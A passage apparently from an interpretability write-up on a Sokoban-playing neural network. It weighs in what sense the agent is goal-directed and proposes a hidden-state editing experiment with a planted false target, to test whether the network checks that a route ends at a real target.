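One can still call the process goal-directed in a modest sense. If the target moves, the backward segment starts from the new position and the route changes with it. If an obstacle blocks one route, another usually forms that also ends at a target. This is more than a fixed habit, and assuming that the agent is trying to get boxes onto targets is a good way to predict its behavior.

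The stronger sense would require the network to check that a candidate route reaches a target before adopting it. Researchers could test for this check with a false target. They would leave the picture of the board unchanged and plant in the hidden state a backward segment that ends on an ordinary floor square, along with the signals that normally stop a route at a target. If the box's forward segment joined the planted one and the agent pushed the box to that square, then the joining step would require only a strong segment, and the target would matter only as the usual source of such segments. The encoder receives the true picture at every tick and might erase the planted segment before the two join, so the researchers would have to keep renewing it, as Bush and colleagues did with their NEVER marks.

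If the network rejected the false target even when the planted segment was strong and stable, it would have to be using other information about where the targets are. The channels that mark targets would be the first place to look for it. Editing those channels together with the planted segment, and then separately, would show whether the network needs only the stopping signal or links a finished route to the presence of a target.
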